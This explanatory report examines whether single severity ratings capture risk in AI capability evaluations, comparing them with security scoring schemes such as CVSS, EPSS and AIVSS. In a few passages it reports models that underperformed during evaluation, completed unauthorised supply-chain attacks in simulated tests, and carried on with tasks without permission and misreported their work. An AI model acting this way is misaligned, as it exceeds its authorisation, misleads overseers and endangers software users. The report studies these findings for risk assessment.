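# Whether a severity rating can represent risk in AI capability evaluations

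## Severity, likelihood and risk, and what a capability evaluation measures

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do, usually under conditions that bring out its best performance. Developers of the most advanced models run these tests before release, mainly in fields where a capable system could help someone cause mass harm, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. They often summarize the results in one rating, such as "High", "Critical", or a level on a numbered scale. Most of these ratings rank models by how bad the harm could be and include little information about how likely it is.

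Suppose two AI systems both have a "High" rating for cyberattack ability. One will run only on its developer's servers, behind filters that catch nearly every harmful request, and the developer can switch it off at any time. The other will be available for anyone to download, and a user with modest skill can remove its safety training. A developer could reasonably release the first system and hold back the second, despite their identical ratings.

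Anthropic described its Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", according to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*. Fable is on general release. Mythos blocks less work in cybersecurity and the life sciences, and only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use it, as TechSpot reported. A test of the underlying model's ability would give the same result for both products, even though they differ in filtering and in who can use them.

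### The terms

Impact is the size of a harm alone, measured in units such as deaths, dollars or days without power. OpenAI's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines "severe harm" as the death or injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which specifies impact but not probability. Severity is how bad the harm would be if it happened. The two words often mean the same thing, but some frameworks also count ease of exploitation toward severity. One example is CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System), the standard 0 to 10 scale for software flaws.

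Exploitability is how easy it is to turn a weakness or a capability into harm, whether or not anyone tries. An unlocked house in a deserted village is highly exploitable but may go a century without a burglary. Likelihood is the probability that the harm occurs in a stated period and setting. Without them, "one per cent" could mean one per cent a year across a country or one per cent a day at a single hospital.

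Risk combines likelihood with severity. In the simplest case it is their product, the expected loss:

risk = likelihood × loss

Two invented cases show how severity and risk can rank threats differently. An attack on a payment network would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening this year, so its expected loss is $1 million. A ransomware campaign against clinics would cost $50 million and has a 1 in 10 chance, so its expected loss is $5 million. The payment network attack is 200 times more severe, but the clinic campaign carries five times the risk. Where several separate harms are possible, the total risk is the sum of their expected losses. A catastrophe may well deserve more weight than its expected loss gives it, but that heavier weight must still be multiplied by a likelihood.

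European Union law also defines risk in two parts. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the definitions in the AI Act, the EU's main statute on artificial intelligence, where "risk" combines the probability of a harm with its severity. *Risk levels*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists probability and severity as separate factors. The Act's definition does not specify how to combine them, and another definition in the same article relies heavily on capability. It defines "systemic risk" as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That definition includes likelihood only loosely, through a reference to "actual or reasonably foreseeable" negative effects.

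Scientists who advise governments define risk in much the same words. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. The report's glossary does not define severity, impact or exploitability, so framework writers can choose their own definitions.

### What a capability evaluation produces

*Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes three evaluation designs that are common among developers. A relative assessment compares a new model with an older one that its developer already judged safe enough to release. A bottleneck assessment tests the skill that experts regard as the main obstacle to an attack. For example, if novices who want a biological weapon usually fail at laboratory work, the assessment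 tests whether the model can get them through it. A threat simulation has people carry out a long part of a mock attack, with or without the model, and compares how often each group succeeds. The difference between the groups is the uplift, which is how much further a person gets with the AI system than with the tools already available.

Designing such a test well means working backwards from a decision. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an official deciding whether to allow the deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official first narrows the threat to insiders, developers who already work at the plant. Insiders know the site, so the ability to scout it from outside matters little, but the ability to move between machines inside the network matters a great deal. The last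 step is to set the threshold at which this skill becomes dangerous. A plausible threshold is that the system's code can spread through the network with a high probability of escaping standard security software.

The result of an evaluation may be a success rate. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench and 42.4 per cent on ExploitGym, two tests of cyber skill, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. The result may also be a level, such as the "Critical" rating OpenAI gave the same model in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this rating means that with the right tools and access the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems without ...".

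The result may also be a judgement about a threshold, often stated in the negative. A month before the launch, OpenAI announced only that it "cannot rule out" critical capabilities (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). This is a weaker claim than saying the model has them, but it can still change what a developer does. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons. Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who says that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Two models can therefore be placed at the same level for different reasons, one because it passed a hard test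 and the other because its testers could not rule out the capability.

Gekker and colleagues give a practical reason for evaluating only capability when the decision is about risk. Experts who look at the results should be able to agree on whether the model has crossed the threshold, and they are far more likely to agree about a skill than about the probability of a disaster. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call capability an imperfect proxy for risk and warn that capability evaluations do not necessarily replace risk estimates. But they also concede that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may yield only a very broad plausible range, which is hard to base a threshold on. Gekker and colleagues do require a justification for why crossing the threshold makes the threat more likely, but it does not have to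 include an estimate of how much more likely, and the final label usually omits the justification.

### From capability to harm

An AI system's ability leads to actual harm only when further conditions are met. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, treats capability as only the potential for harm; whether harm occurs also depends on where the system runs, what the user intends and what filters apply to its output. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws the same distinction with the example of a model skilled at cyber offence. The model is a hazard, the attack is an event, and the damage to infrastructure is a consequence. Defenders can use the same skills, so the hazard may never lead to an attack.

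Spelled out in full, the chain has six links, and different kinds of evidence bear on each.

| Link | Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Can the system do it? | Capability tests |
| Safeguards or propensity | Do safeguards let a harmful request through, or does the system act unprompted? | Safeguard tests for the former, propensity tests for the latter |
| Access | Can someone with harmful intent use the system? | Threat intelligence, the developer's access rules |
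| Attempt | Do they try? | Threat intelligence, records of misuse |
| Success | Does the attempt work? | Threat simulations in part, records of attacks |
| Damage | How much harm follows? | Records of past incidents, models of consequences |

Capability tests address only the top row, and their results are estimates. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models performed below their true ability during evaluation. They also cite a study in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

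Safeguards are measures that block, limit or detect harmful use, such as training a model to refuse or running a separate filter over its answers. Testers check them by trying to get harmful help from the model anyway. This work is separate from capability testing, and the Frontier Model Forum's report excludes it, along with alignment and the monitoring of harm after release.

Propensity, how often a system does a harmful thing it is able to do, needs its own tests because a system can cause harm without being asked to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that examines advanced models, ran GPT-6 Astra through simulated cybersecurity work. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that in 29.2 per cent of runs the model completed an unauthorised attack on the supply chain that delivers software to users. The figure for the earlier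 GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 per cent. These rates apply to one setup, without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the institute cautioned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may have caused some of the behaviour. When a system causes harm unprompted, the access and attempt links also change meaning, because no ill-intentioned user is needed. They then depend on how often ordinary work puts the system in a situation that triggers the behaviour.

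For misuse by people, the access and attempt links depend on facts about the world outside the laboratory. Threat intelligence is the collection of such facts, including who mounts attacks, with what means and for what purpose. Zhang argues that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, and proposes that they specify six attributes before testing: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A tester could use such a profile to decide whether to recruit novices or experts for a simulation. Estimating likelihood, however, requires knowing how many such attackers exist and how many of them will try this year, which the profile would not show.

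Threat simulations partly measure how likely an attempted attack is to succeed, since they record how often people who start a mock attack complete it. But real targets have defenders. Gekker and colleagues point out that malicious code that basic security products would catch will probably cause no damage on a monitored network. When attacks do get through, backups, emergency services and spare capacity limit the damage.

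A misuse harm occurs only if every link holds, so the probabilities multiply. In another invented example, 200 people with harmful intent can reach a system in one year, half of them make one attempt, the safeguards let 10 per cent of attempts through, and 5 per cent of those succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5, or one every two years. If the developer vets its users so that only two such people can reach the system, the expected number falls to 0.005, or one every 200 years, even though the system's capability has not changed.

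A more capable system probably attracts more attempts and makes each more likely to succeed, so a capability rating carries some information about likelihood. How much is an empirical question, and the arithmetic gives no reason to expect that it is enough for the rating to represent risk.

### What a deployment decision chooses between

A developer with a finished model has roughly four options: release it, release it with safeguards, limit access to it, or delay. Release without safeguards suits a model that is clearly weaker than others already in safe use. The other options each act on particular steps that lead to harm. Safeguards lower the share of harmful requests that get through. Limited access reduces the number of people who could misuse the model. Delay allows time to improve the safeguards or the defences of likely targets, but it forgoes whatever good the model would have done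 in the meantime.

Developers combine these options and switch between them while capability stays the same or rises. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organisations use a Mythos-class model because it considered no existing safeguards sufficient, then released a public version with safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra broadly with a "Critical" rating because it judged that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It limited the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

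OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the concerns went beyond the model's greater power. In internal tests, it sometimes carried on with tasks without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope. These are findings about propensity, which a scale of capability levels cannot record.

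A developer cannot undo the release of a model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy. While it hosts the model itself, it can tighten a filter, close an account or shut the system down. Once the weights are published, it can do none of these things, as Zhang stresses, and users can remove the safeguards themselves. The developer therefore has to judge the later links before release, for all future users at once.

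Developers' frameworks also differ in how much of the chain they require assessors to examine. Some attach a fixed set of safeguards to each capability level, so the rating largely determines the decision. Others, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, require a second assessment of overall risk once the safeguards are in place.

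## How scoring frameworks define severity, exploitability and likelihood

Computer security has relied on single severity ratings for two decades, with much the same labels that AI developers now use, and the people who maintain those ratings are unusually open about what the ratings leave out. According to *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation* (Mell, Spring and colleagues, 2022), a US government advisory council asked a group of security experts in 2003 to design a common scale for software flaws, which became the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, took over CVSS in 2005 and released version 4.0 in November 2023. Scores run from 0 to 10, with Medium starting at 4.0, High at 7.0 and Critical at 9.0.

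### The parts of a CVSS score

The specification, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), sorts the inputs, called metrics, into groups. Three of the groups affect the score.

Base metrics describe properties of a flaw that stay the same over time and across users. Five concern exploitability, which FIRST defines as the "ease and technical means" of exploiting the flaw. They record whether an attacker can attack over a network or must physically handle the machine, whether the attack has to defeat built-in defences, whether it depends on circumstances such as winning a timing race, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim has to do something such as open a file. Six more record the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, with three for the flawed system and three for any other systems the attack reaches.

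The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity, which changes as attackers develop tools to exploit the flaw. Environmental metrics adapt the score to one organisation. A hospital might record that availability matters more than secrecy for a certain machine, or that the machine is on a network nobody can reach from the internet. A fourth group, Supplemental, records other facts, such as whether an attacker could automate the attack against many targets, but these never change the score.

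Because the same score can be calculated from different inputs, FIRST asks publishers to label which metrics they used. CVSS-B uses only Base metrics, CVSS-BT adds Threat metrics to Base, CVSS-BE adds Environmental metrics to Base, and CVSS-BTE uses all three groups. Publishers typically provide only CVSS-B. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's catalogue of known flaws, supplies Base metrics and leaves the rest to users, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*. NVD can hardly supply the Environmental metrics itself, because only the organisation running a system knows how that system is set up.

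A capability rating for an AI model resembles a CVSS-B score in this respect. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the two Anthropic products built on the same model, would share "Base" values but have different "Environmental" values.

### How exploitability enters the score

Version 3.1, which NVD still supports, has a formula short enough to work by hand. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* gives it in two parts. For a flaw whose damage stays within the security boundary of the vulnerable component ("scope unchanged"), they are:

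exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − confidentiality) × (1 − integrity) × (1 − availability)]

The Base score is the sum of the impact and exploitability subscores, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If the impact subscore is zero, the Base score is also zero.

An analyst picks a word for each metric, such as "Network" or "High", and a fixed table converts the word into a number. Take a flaw that anyone can attack over a network, with low complexity, no prior privileges and no action by a victim, and that leads to a total loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The table gives 0.85 for the network, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 each for the absence of privileges and user action, and 0.56 for each high impact:

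exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

impact = 6.42 × [1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44] = 5.87

The sum is 9.76, which rounds up to 9.8, a Critical score. If the attacker needs physical access to the machine and nothing else changes, the first factor drops from 0.85 to 0.2, exploitability falls to 0.91, and the score falls to 6.8.

| Flaw (scope unchanged) | Exploitability | Impact | Base score |
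|---|---|---|---|
| Easy attack over a network, total loss | 3.89 | 5.87 | 9.8 (Critical) |
| Same flaw, physical access needed | 0.91 | 5.87 | 6.8 (Medium) |
| As hard to exploit as the scale allows, total loss | 0.12 | 5.87 | 6.0 (Medium) |
| Easy attack over a network, slight loss of confidentiality only | 3.89 | 1.41 | 5.3 (Medium) |

The third flaw has about a thirtieth of the first flaw's exploitability but more than half its score, because the CVSS formula adds exploitability to impact. A severe flaw that hardly anyone could exploit therefore stays in the middle of the scale. Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by impact, so a likelihood near zero brings it near zero.

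The numbers between 0 and 1 are not probabilities. A value of 0.85 for a network attack does not mean that 85 per cent of attempts succeed, or that attackers ever target 85 per cent of such flaws. As Mell and colleagues explain, FIRST's CVSS working group sorted a set of real flaws into five severity levels, and contract mathematicians then built an equation whose scores would roughly reproduce the sorting. The specification does not justify the individual constants. The inputs to the Base score also stay the same when criminals start or stop using a flaw, so two flaws can both score 9.8 even if attackers exploit one every day and have ignored the other for ten years.

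One metric comes close to measuring likelihood. FIRST gives network attacks a higher value because more people could launch them than could attack a device they have to touch. The metric does not estimate how many of those people will try.

The version 3.1 equation is meant to represent the opinion of the experts who maintain CVSS, and Mell and colleagues tested whether it does. Twelve of those experts compared 66 combinations of metric values, which together cover 90 per cent of the flaws in NVD. The published scores differed from the closest scoring system consistent with the experts' pooled judgements by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. This close fit supports the equation as a summary of expert opinion about severity, but the experiment used no data on attacks.

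For version 4.0, FIRST dropped the equation and built the scores directly from expert comparisons. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) describes how the working group grouped about 15 million possible combinations of metric values into 270 sets, asked experts which of two sets was more severe, and ranked the sets with the algorithm used to rank chess players. Five members then marked where Low, Medium, High and Critical should begin, and the group averaged their answers. The gap in ranking points between two sets predicts how often an expert would judge the higher-ranked set to be more severe, so the probability in this method is about expert judgments.

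### Worst cases and missing information

Only one of the metrics that determine a version 4.0 score is defined using the word "likelihood". FIRST defines this metric, Exploit Maturity, as a measure of the likelihood of an attack on the flaw. An analyst chooses one of three values: "Attacked" if someone has attacked the flaw or built a tool that makes attacking it easy, "Proof-of-Concept" if demonstration code is public but there are no known attacks, or "Unreported" if there is no sign of either. One could estimate a likelihood from this kind of evidence, but the values don't include a percentage or a time period.

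An analyst who has no reliable information leaves the Exploit Maturity metric undefined, and the calculation treats the flaw as "Attacked". Similarly, the Environmental metrics for the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability default to "High". A Base score therefore reflects the worst case for anything that hasn't been checked, and threat information can only lower it. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes Base scores as "system-agnostic, worst-case severity".

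When a company announces a flaw but gives no details, NVD analysts score it 10.0, the maximum. This is defensible as a precaution, but a 10.0 can then mean either that a flaw is known to be extremely severe or that almost nothing is known about it. AI ratings that rest on "cannot rule out" have the same ambiguity.

According to FIRST's user guide, CVSS Base scores measure severity and "should not be used alone to assess risk". NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Many organisations still treat the scores as measures of risk. Christopher Turner, a senior adviser to the NVD programme, called relying only on Base metrics "simply incorrect" in README's *CVSS 4.0 is shaking up vulnerability management. Here’s what’s changed*.

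FIRST considers a CVSS-BTE score, which adds Threat and Environmental metrics to the Base metrics, "much closer to 'Risk'", provided an organisation makes full use of the added metrics. It is closer because it reflects evidence about attackers and the system's defences. But it still contains no probability, and FIRST lists several things outside the scope of CVSS, including the number of customers affected and the money lost in a breach. Without those, an organisation cannot work out an expected loss, even if it knows how likely the attack is.

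### EPSS and a second meaning of exploitability

FIRST also runs EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates only likelihood. Every day it gives each published flaw a probability, from 0 to 1, that somebody will observe at least one attempt to exploit it in the next 30 days. Its developers train a statistical model on records of past attempts to find which features tend to go with exploitation, such as the vendor, the type of weakness, online discussion and the availability of attack code. EPSS appeared in 2021 and has reached version 4, according to Wikipedia's *Exploit Prediction Scoring System*.

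FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions* introduces EPSS as "a measure of exploitability", meaning how probable an attempted attack is. In CVSS, FIRST uses the same word for how easy an attack would be. Someone who reads that a flaw has "high exploitability" therefore has to find out which scale the writer meant. Terminology is no more consistent elsewhere. For example, CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, describes severity as "a component of impact" in its guidance on EPSS.

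EPSS scores can be combined because they are probabilities. Suppose a server has ten flaws, each with an EPSS score of 0.05, and the attempts to exploit them are independent. The chance of an attempt on at least one of them is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. FIRST points out that users can combine EPSS scores in this way across a laptop or a whole office, but that they cannot combine CVSS severity scores.

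EPSS covers only the "attempt" link in the chain from capability to harm. The attempt may fail, or it may happen far from the organisation reading the score. EPSS does not estimate impact either, and FIRST says that nobody should treat it as a complete picture of risk. FIRST also tells defenders who have direct evidence of attacks to go by that evidence and ignore the score. The data is also limited because sensors record only the attacks they can detect, so a flaw with no recorded exploitation may still have been exploited.

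### Matrices, sums and decision trees

Other frameworks try to cover both likelihood and impact. The Risk Rating Methodology from OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, scores the two separately before combining them. The assessor scores eight likelihood factors from 0 to 9. Four cover the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and numbers. The other four cover how easy the flaw is to find and to exploit, how widely people know about it, and how likely defenders are to notice an attack. The average is the likelihood score. The assessor scores impact the same way, using factors such as lost data, financial damage and harm to reputation. An average below 3 is Low, from 3 to below 6 is Medium, and 6 or above is High.

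A three-by-three matrix then combines the two labels into one, ranging from Note (low likelihood, low impact) to Critical (high likelihood, high impact). OWASP calls the result "overall risk severity", so "severity" here means the combination of likelihood and impact, which most other writers would call risk. OWASP counts ease of exploitation toward likelihood, whereas CVSS counts it toward severity. The final label loses information, because a rare disaster (low likelihood, high impact) and a frequent nuisance (high likelihood, low impact) are both rated Medium. The likelihood score is not a probability, so an average of 6 does not mean 60 per cent, and the method attaches no time period to it.

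DREAD, which Microsoft engineers devised in the early 2000s, replaces the matrix with the sum or average of five ratings that an assessor gives each threat: damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Three of the five concern how easily an attacker could find the weakness and use it reliably, and none concerns whether anyone wants to. On a scale of 1 to 10, an attack that would ruin every customer but is very hard to find, mount and repeat might get 10 for damage, 10 for affected users and 1 for each of the others, a total of 23. A harmless prank that anyone can find and repeat might get 2 for damage, 2 for affected users and 10 for each of the others, a total of 34. The prank may happen far more often, but its higher total doesn't show that its frequency makes up for how little harm it does.

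SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, replaces the score with a decision tree. The analyst answers a few questions, each answer selects a branch, and the last branch ends in an action. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has a version for deciding how urgently to fix a flaw. The analyst assesses whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw or public demonstration code exists, whether attackers can automate the attack, whether success gives them partial or total control, and how much essential services and public well-being depend on the affected system. The result is one of four actions, Track, Track*, Attend or Act, which range from routine monitoring to a fix as soon as possible.

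SSVC treats likelihood much as the CVSS Threat group does, as evidence of exploitation, but it uses that evidence to reach a decision through steps anyone can retrace. A company that writes a patch and a hospital that installs it can use different decision trees because they have different decisions to make. The drawback is that someone must decide in advance what action each combination of answers calls for, including how much public harm outweighs how much inconvenience. A numerical score leaves that judgement to the reader, who may not realise they still have to make it.

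### AIVSS and AI agents

OWASP has extended the CVSS approach to AI agents, which plan and act through external tools. It released version 0.8 of its scoring system, AIVSS, on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security vendor Spektion still listed the version as 0.8 in mid-2026.

The idea behind it is that an agent's abilities amplify ordinary software flaws. OWASP gives the example of a flaw that exposes a database. In a passive reporting tool the flaw is dangerous, but an agent that can read the data, interpret them and email them to a competitor on its own could turn the same flaw into a catastrophe. An assessor starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and adds an uplift (a different thing from the uplift that threat simulations measure):

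uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The factor sum adds up scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for ten characteristics of the agent, including its autonomy, tools, memory and ability to modify itself. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 by default or if demonstration code exists, and 0.50 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

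Suppose a flaw has a CVSS score of 5.0 and sits in an agent with a factor sum of 6. If demonstration code is circulating and there are no safeguards, the uplift is 5 × 0.6 × 0.97 = 2.91, and the final score is 7.9, or High. If no exploit is known, the score falls to 6.5. If demonstration code exists but the safeguards are strong, the score is 5.3.

AIVSS covers more of the chain than CVSS-B does, including safeguards and signs of attack, but it still doesn't include probability. OWASP argues that assessors need to shift from "exploitability" to "probability" because agents do not behave the same way every time, yet the formula treats this unpredictability as just one of the ten characteristics, with a value of 0, 0.5 or 1. The treatment of safeguards is harder to defend if the score is meant to follow risk. The mitigation factor cannot go below 0.67, so even the strongest safeguards lower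 a score by only a third. In the earlier invented example, vetting users cut the expected number of successful attacks a hundredfold, far more than the factor can reflect. OWASP justifies this floor on the grounds that agents behave in ways that tested safeguards cannot fully cover. It describes 0.67 as a provisional value, chosen by consensus, which data from real deployments should eventually correct.

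OWASP also cautions that the scores are ordinal, so they rank flaws without measuring the distance between them. It tells users to treat 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent and never to average scores across flaws. This advice is sound, but it is somewhat at odds with the formula, which adds ten coarse ratings and multiplies the result by two more.

OWASP's guidance on acting on a score notes that a flaw with a CVSS score of 2.1 can have an AIVSS score of 7.1 if the agent around it is powerful enough. The right response is then to restrict the agent, since patching the flaw would barely reduce the risk. Another flaw might score 7.1 mainly because of its own severity, and the right response is then to patch it. Only the component values distinguish the two cases, and OWASP makes recording them optional. Its project team is also working on an SSVC-style decision tree for use alongside the score.

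The table compares how each framework handles the three terms.

| Framework | What it calls severity | Where exploitability sits | Does likelihood appear? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS-B | Ease of attack and impact together, in the worst case | Inside severity, as ease | No | Score from 0 to 10, with a label |
| CVSS-BTE | The same, adjusted for known attacks and the user's own systems | Inside severity, as ease | Partly, as evidence of attacks | Score from 0 to 10, with a label |
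| EPSS | Does not rate severity | It is the output, and means the probability of an attempt | Yes, over 30 days | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| SSVC (CISA's tree) | No severity score; impact is a set of branches | Mainly in the question about automation | Partly, as evidence of exploitation | An action |
| OWASP Risk Rating | Likelihood and impact combined | Inside likelihood | Yes, as an average from 0 to 9 | Label from a matrix |
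| DREAD | No separate term; damage and affected users are two of the five ratings | One of the five ratings | No, only ease of discovery and attack | Sum or average |
| AIVSS 0.8 | CVSS score, raised for the agent's abilities and lowered for safeguards | Inside the CVSS score | Partly, through the threat multiplier | Score from 0 to 10, with a label |

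## When one rating is enough for a decision: the theoretical argument

Any short rating leaves something out. A severity-only rating leaves out likelihood. This omission is harmless for some decisions and misleading for others, and we can use simple arithmetic to tell which.

### When severity puts harms in the right order

Suppose a developer can afford to guard against only one of two harms this year. Harm A would cost $10 million and has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening within the year, so its expected loss is $10,000. Harm B would cost $500,000 and has a 10 per cent chance, so its expected loss is $50,000. Ranking the harms by severity would put A first, even though B is the greater risk.

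Let L be the loss from each harm and p its yearly probability. A carries more risk than B when

p(A) × L(A) > p(B) × L(B)

Dividing both sides by p(A) × L(B) gives

L(A) ÷ L(B) > p(B) ÷ p(A)

So ranking by severity gives the right order only if the ratio of the losses exceeds the inverse ratio of the probabilities. A's loss is 20 times B's, but B is 100 times as likely, so the ranking is wrong here. If B had only a 1 per cent chance, it would be ten times as likely as A, and the ranking would be right.

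The condition is easy to meet when the probabilities are close together. If no harm on a list is more than ten times as likely as any other, and every harm at one severity level is more than ten times as severe as any harm at the level below, then ranking by level never puts a smaller risk above a larger one.

Real hazards can be much less uniform. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, compiled figures on 12 hazards of blood transfusion in Canada, mostly viruses. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, and Epstein-Barr virus a severity of 100 and a frequency of 0.9. HIV is 1,000 times as severe, but Epstein-Barr is 900,000 times as common, so multiplying severity by frequency gives 0.1 for HIV and 90 for Epstein-Barr.

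The severity numbers are the researchers' own judgements. They think the data contain no very large risks because blood services had concentrated on reducing those risks, so the results don't justify relaxing precautions against HIV. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk managers separate inherent risk, the level before any safeguards, from residual risk, the level that remains afterwards. A ranking by residual risk can show where to spend additional money, but not which existing safeguards are safe to remove.

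### One rating, two decisions

A developer with one finished model has to choose between releasing it and restricting it, not rank it against others. Suppose misuse would cost $10 million, and a restriction costing $20,000, including the benefits users lose, would prevent it entirely. If the chance of misuse is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $10,000, and the developer should release the model. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected loss is $100,000, and the developer should restrict it, even though the severity rating is the same.

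The break-even probability is the cost of the restriction divided by the loss it prevents, here $20,000 ÷ $10 million, or 0.2 per cent. If the restriction prevented only half the misuse, the break-even probability would be 0.4 per cent.

More generally, a summary is sufficient for a decision only if no detail it drops would change the choice. A severity-only rating meets this condition if and only if the plausible probabilities all fall on the same side of the break-even point. A developer who knows that the chance of misuse is above the break-even point of 0.2 per cent doesn't need to know whether it is 1 per cent or 5 per cent. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, put this in terms of the value of information: information that cannot change a decision has no value, even if it makes predictions more accurate.

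Severity alone can therefore settle some decisions. If the possible loss is $10 billion and the restriction still costs $20,000, the break-even probability is 1 in 500,000, and almost any realistic estimate of the probability would favour the restriction. But if the restriction means withholding a flagship product at a cost of $1 billion, the break-even probability is 10 per cent, and the developer needs to know a good deal about likelihood. A severity-only rating works best for choosing cheap safeguards against enormous harms, and much less well for deciding whether to release a valuable model.

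People who use the same rating can also need different details. Suppose a software flaw has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a successful attack on any organisation that runs the software, and fixing it costs $20,000. A hospital that would lose $10 million in an attack has an expected loss of $100,000, so it should pay for the fix. A bakery that would lose $50,000 has an expected loss of $500 and should pay only if the chance of an attack is above 40 per cent. It could therefore ignore a warning that the chance had risen to 5 per cent.

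Gekker and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI evaluations. They imagine an official who cares only about infrastructure in one jurisdiction over the coming year. If that jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the evaluation can leave out attacks on them. An official in a neighboring jurisdiction with a reactor would need that information.

### Adding and multiplying scores

The obvious fix is to rate likelihood as well and combine the two ratings into one. Most combined ratings start from ordinal scales, whose steps have no fixed size, as with AIVSS scores.

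Adding ordinal scores can work, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log(risk) = log(likelihood) + log(loss)

The sum of the severity and likelihood scores rises and falls with the risk if every step on either scale multiplies the loss or probability by the same factor, such as 10, but not if the factors differ. Suppose each severity step multiplies the loss by 10 and each likelihood step doubles the probability. If the risk at scores of (0,0) is one unit, the risk at severity score s and likelihood score l is 10ˢ × 2ˡ.

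| Severity score | Likelihood score | Sum | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 1,000 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

The profiles (3,0) and (0,3) tie at 3, although one risk is 125 times the other. The profile (1,0) has the lowest sum but a larger risk than (0,3). An assessor could correct the sum by counting each likelihood step as about 0.3 of a severity step, since 10 to the power of 0.3 is about 2. But the assessor would need to know how much each step multiplies the probability or the loss, and many people use ordinal scales because they do not know that. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, also adds severity and likelihood scores.

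Multiplying the scores causes errors even when the steps on the two scales match. Suppose each step on both scales is a factor of ten. A harm with severity 5 and likelihood 1 has a product of 5, and a harm with severity 3 and likelihood 2 has a product of 6. The first harm has the lower product but carries ten times the risk. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) gives an example scheme that labels scores of 1 to 5 "low" and scores of 6 to 10 "medium". That scheme would label the larger risk "low" and the smaller one "medium".

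### Risk matrices

A risk matrix, like the one in OWASP's method for rating software flaws, replaces the sum or product with a table of categories or colours. Such matrices are also common in medicine, engineering and government.

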